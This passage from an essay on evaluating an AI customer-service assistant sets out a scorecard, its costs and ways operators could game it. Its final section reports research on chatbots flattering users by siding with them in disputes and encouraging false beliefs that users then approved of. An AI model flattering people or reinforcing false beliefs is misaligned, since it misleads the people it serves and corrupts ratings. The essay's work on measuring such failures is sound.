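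### A scorecard for one service

Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask an energy supplier about their bills. Its AI assistant closes 70% of the contacts that start with it, and customers who leave a rating rate it 4.4 out of 5, the same as they rate human workers. For one month, the supplier sends 1,000 randomly chosen customers straight to a worker. A week after each contact, it tries to phone 400 customers from each group and reaches 300. Test callers also make 45 calls to each service.

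| Measure | Assistant first | Straight to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within an hour | 58% | 49% |
| Solved within seven days | 72% | 81% |
| Customer's own time, for the slowest tenth | Over 50 minutes | Over 35 minutes |
| Came back about the same problem, on any channel | 24% | 24% |
| Gave up with the problem unsolved | 16% | 7% |
| Wrong answers to test callers | 6 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The assistant is better for people with quick questions and worse for the rest. Nine percentage points more customers gave up with the assistant, which accounts for the whole difference in problems solved. Repeat contact is the same in both groups, so a supplier that relied on that measure would wrongly conclude that the assistant solved just as many problems.

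With 300 answers per group, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so the assistant is probably worse than the workers, but perhaps only slightly. The 100 customers in each group who didn't answer the phone add more doubt. Depending on whether their problems were solved, the assistant solved between 54% and 79% of problems in the full sample, and the workers between 61% and 86%. The supplier would learn more by trying those customers again than by phoning a few hundred new people.

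The supplier can use the test calls to help decide what to fix. If five of the assistant's six wrong answers concerned customers who had moved house partway through a billing period, the supplier can send those questions straight to workers and repeat the test. It should also check the answers given to people who are likely to struggle, such as those with a speech disability. If they make up 5% of customers, they would account for only 15 of the 300 answers, so the supplier would need to sample more of them.

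If a contact costs $6 with a worker and $1 with the assistant, and 30% of the assistant's contacts go on to a worker, the assistant saves $3.20 per contact. The follow-up calls would cost $4,800, the test calls about $540, and sending 1,000 people straight to workers would forgo $3,200 of savings. Running the scorecard twice a year would cost less than 5% of what the assistant saves. A small charity with 200 contacts a month couldn't afford all of this, but it could phone 20 people.

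### Can an operator game the scorecard?

Once managers' bonuses or a regulator's decisions depend on a measure, some operators will improve the number without improving the service. One eBay seller phoned a buyer and threatened him over negative feedback. An operator could also hand difficult customers to human workers, as Nubank's researchers point out, or hide its phone number to reduce repeat contact. It could survey only the people most likely to be pleased, much as Social Security surveys only callers who have spoken to a worker.

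This is a good argument against relying on a single measure, but it is weaker against a scorecard that combines several. Hiding the phone number would lower repeat contact but raise the share of customers who gave up. Handing over every hard case wouldn't improve the score either, because the scorecard covers each customer's problem to its end, whoever solves it. An operator could still cheat by choosing which customers to phone or by recognising the test callers, so someone outside the service should draw the sample and write the test cases.

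Secrecy is another defence. The score that Nosko and Tadelis built was useful partly because neither buyers nor sellers could see it, so sellers had no reason to target it. A public agency can't hide its results without losing the public's trust, but it can publish the results and the method while keeping the next round of test cases secret.

### Pleased by a wrong answer

Recipients can be wrong about whether a service helped them. Stanford University (2026) describes research in *Science* in which chatbots often took the user's side in personal disputes, even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. People whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and preferred the agreeable AI. An assistant trained on ratings could therefore learn to tell a customer that her complaint is justified when it isn't.

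Surveying people a week later reveals a mistake only if they have discovered it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that users gave above-average approval to exchanges that could undermine their judgement. A few people regretted sending personal messages that the AI had drafted, one of them "instantly". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that the AI encouraged still held them, so a survey would have recorded them as satisfied.

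The same could happen in an ordinary service. If a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may thank it for a clear answer and never learn of the mistake. Test callers can catch such an error if they happen to try a similar case. A benefits specialist can check more reliably by comparing a random sample of answers with the claimants' files. The agency can then contact anyone it misinformed.

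Sometimes the recipient is unhappy even though the service made the right decision. A customer who isn't owed a refund may say that her problem wasn't solved, and paying her would improve the score at other customers' expense. The follow-up should therefore include a question about whether she got what she wanted, and separate questions about whether she understood the reason for the decision and knew how to challenge it. If the specialist finds that the refusal was correct, it shouldn't count as an unsolved problem, but an explanation she couldn't follow should still count against the service.
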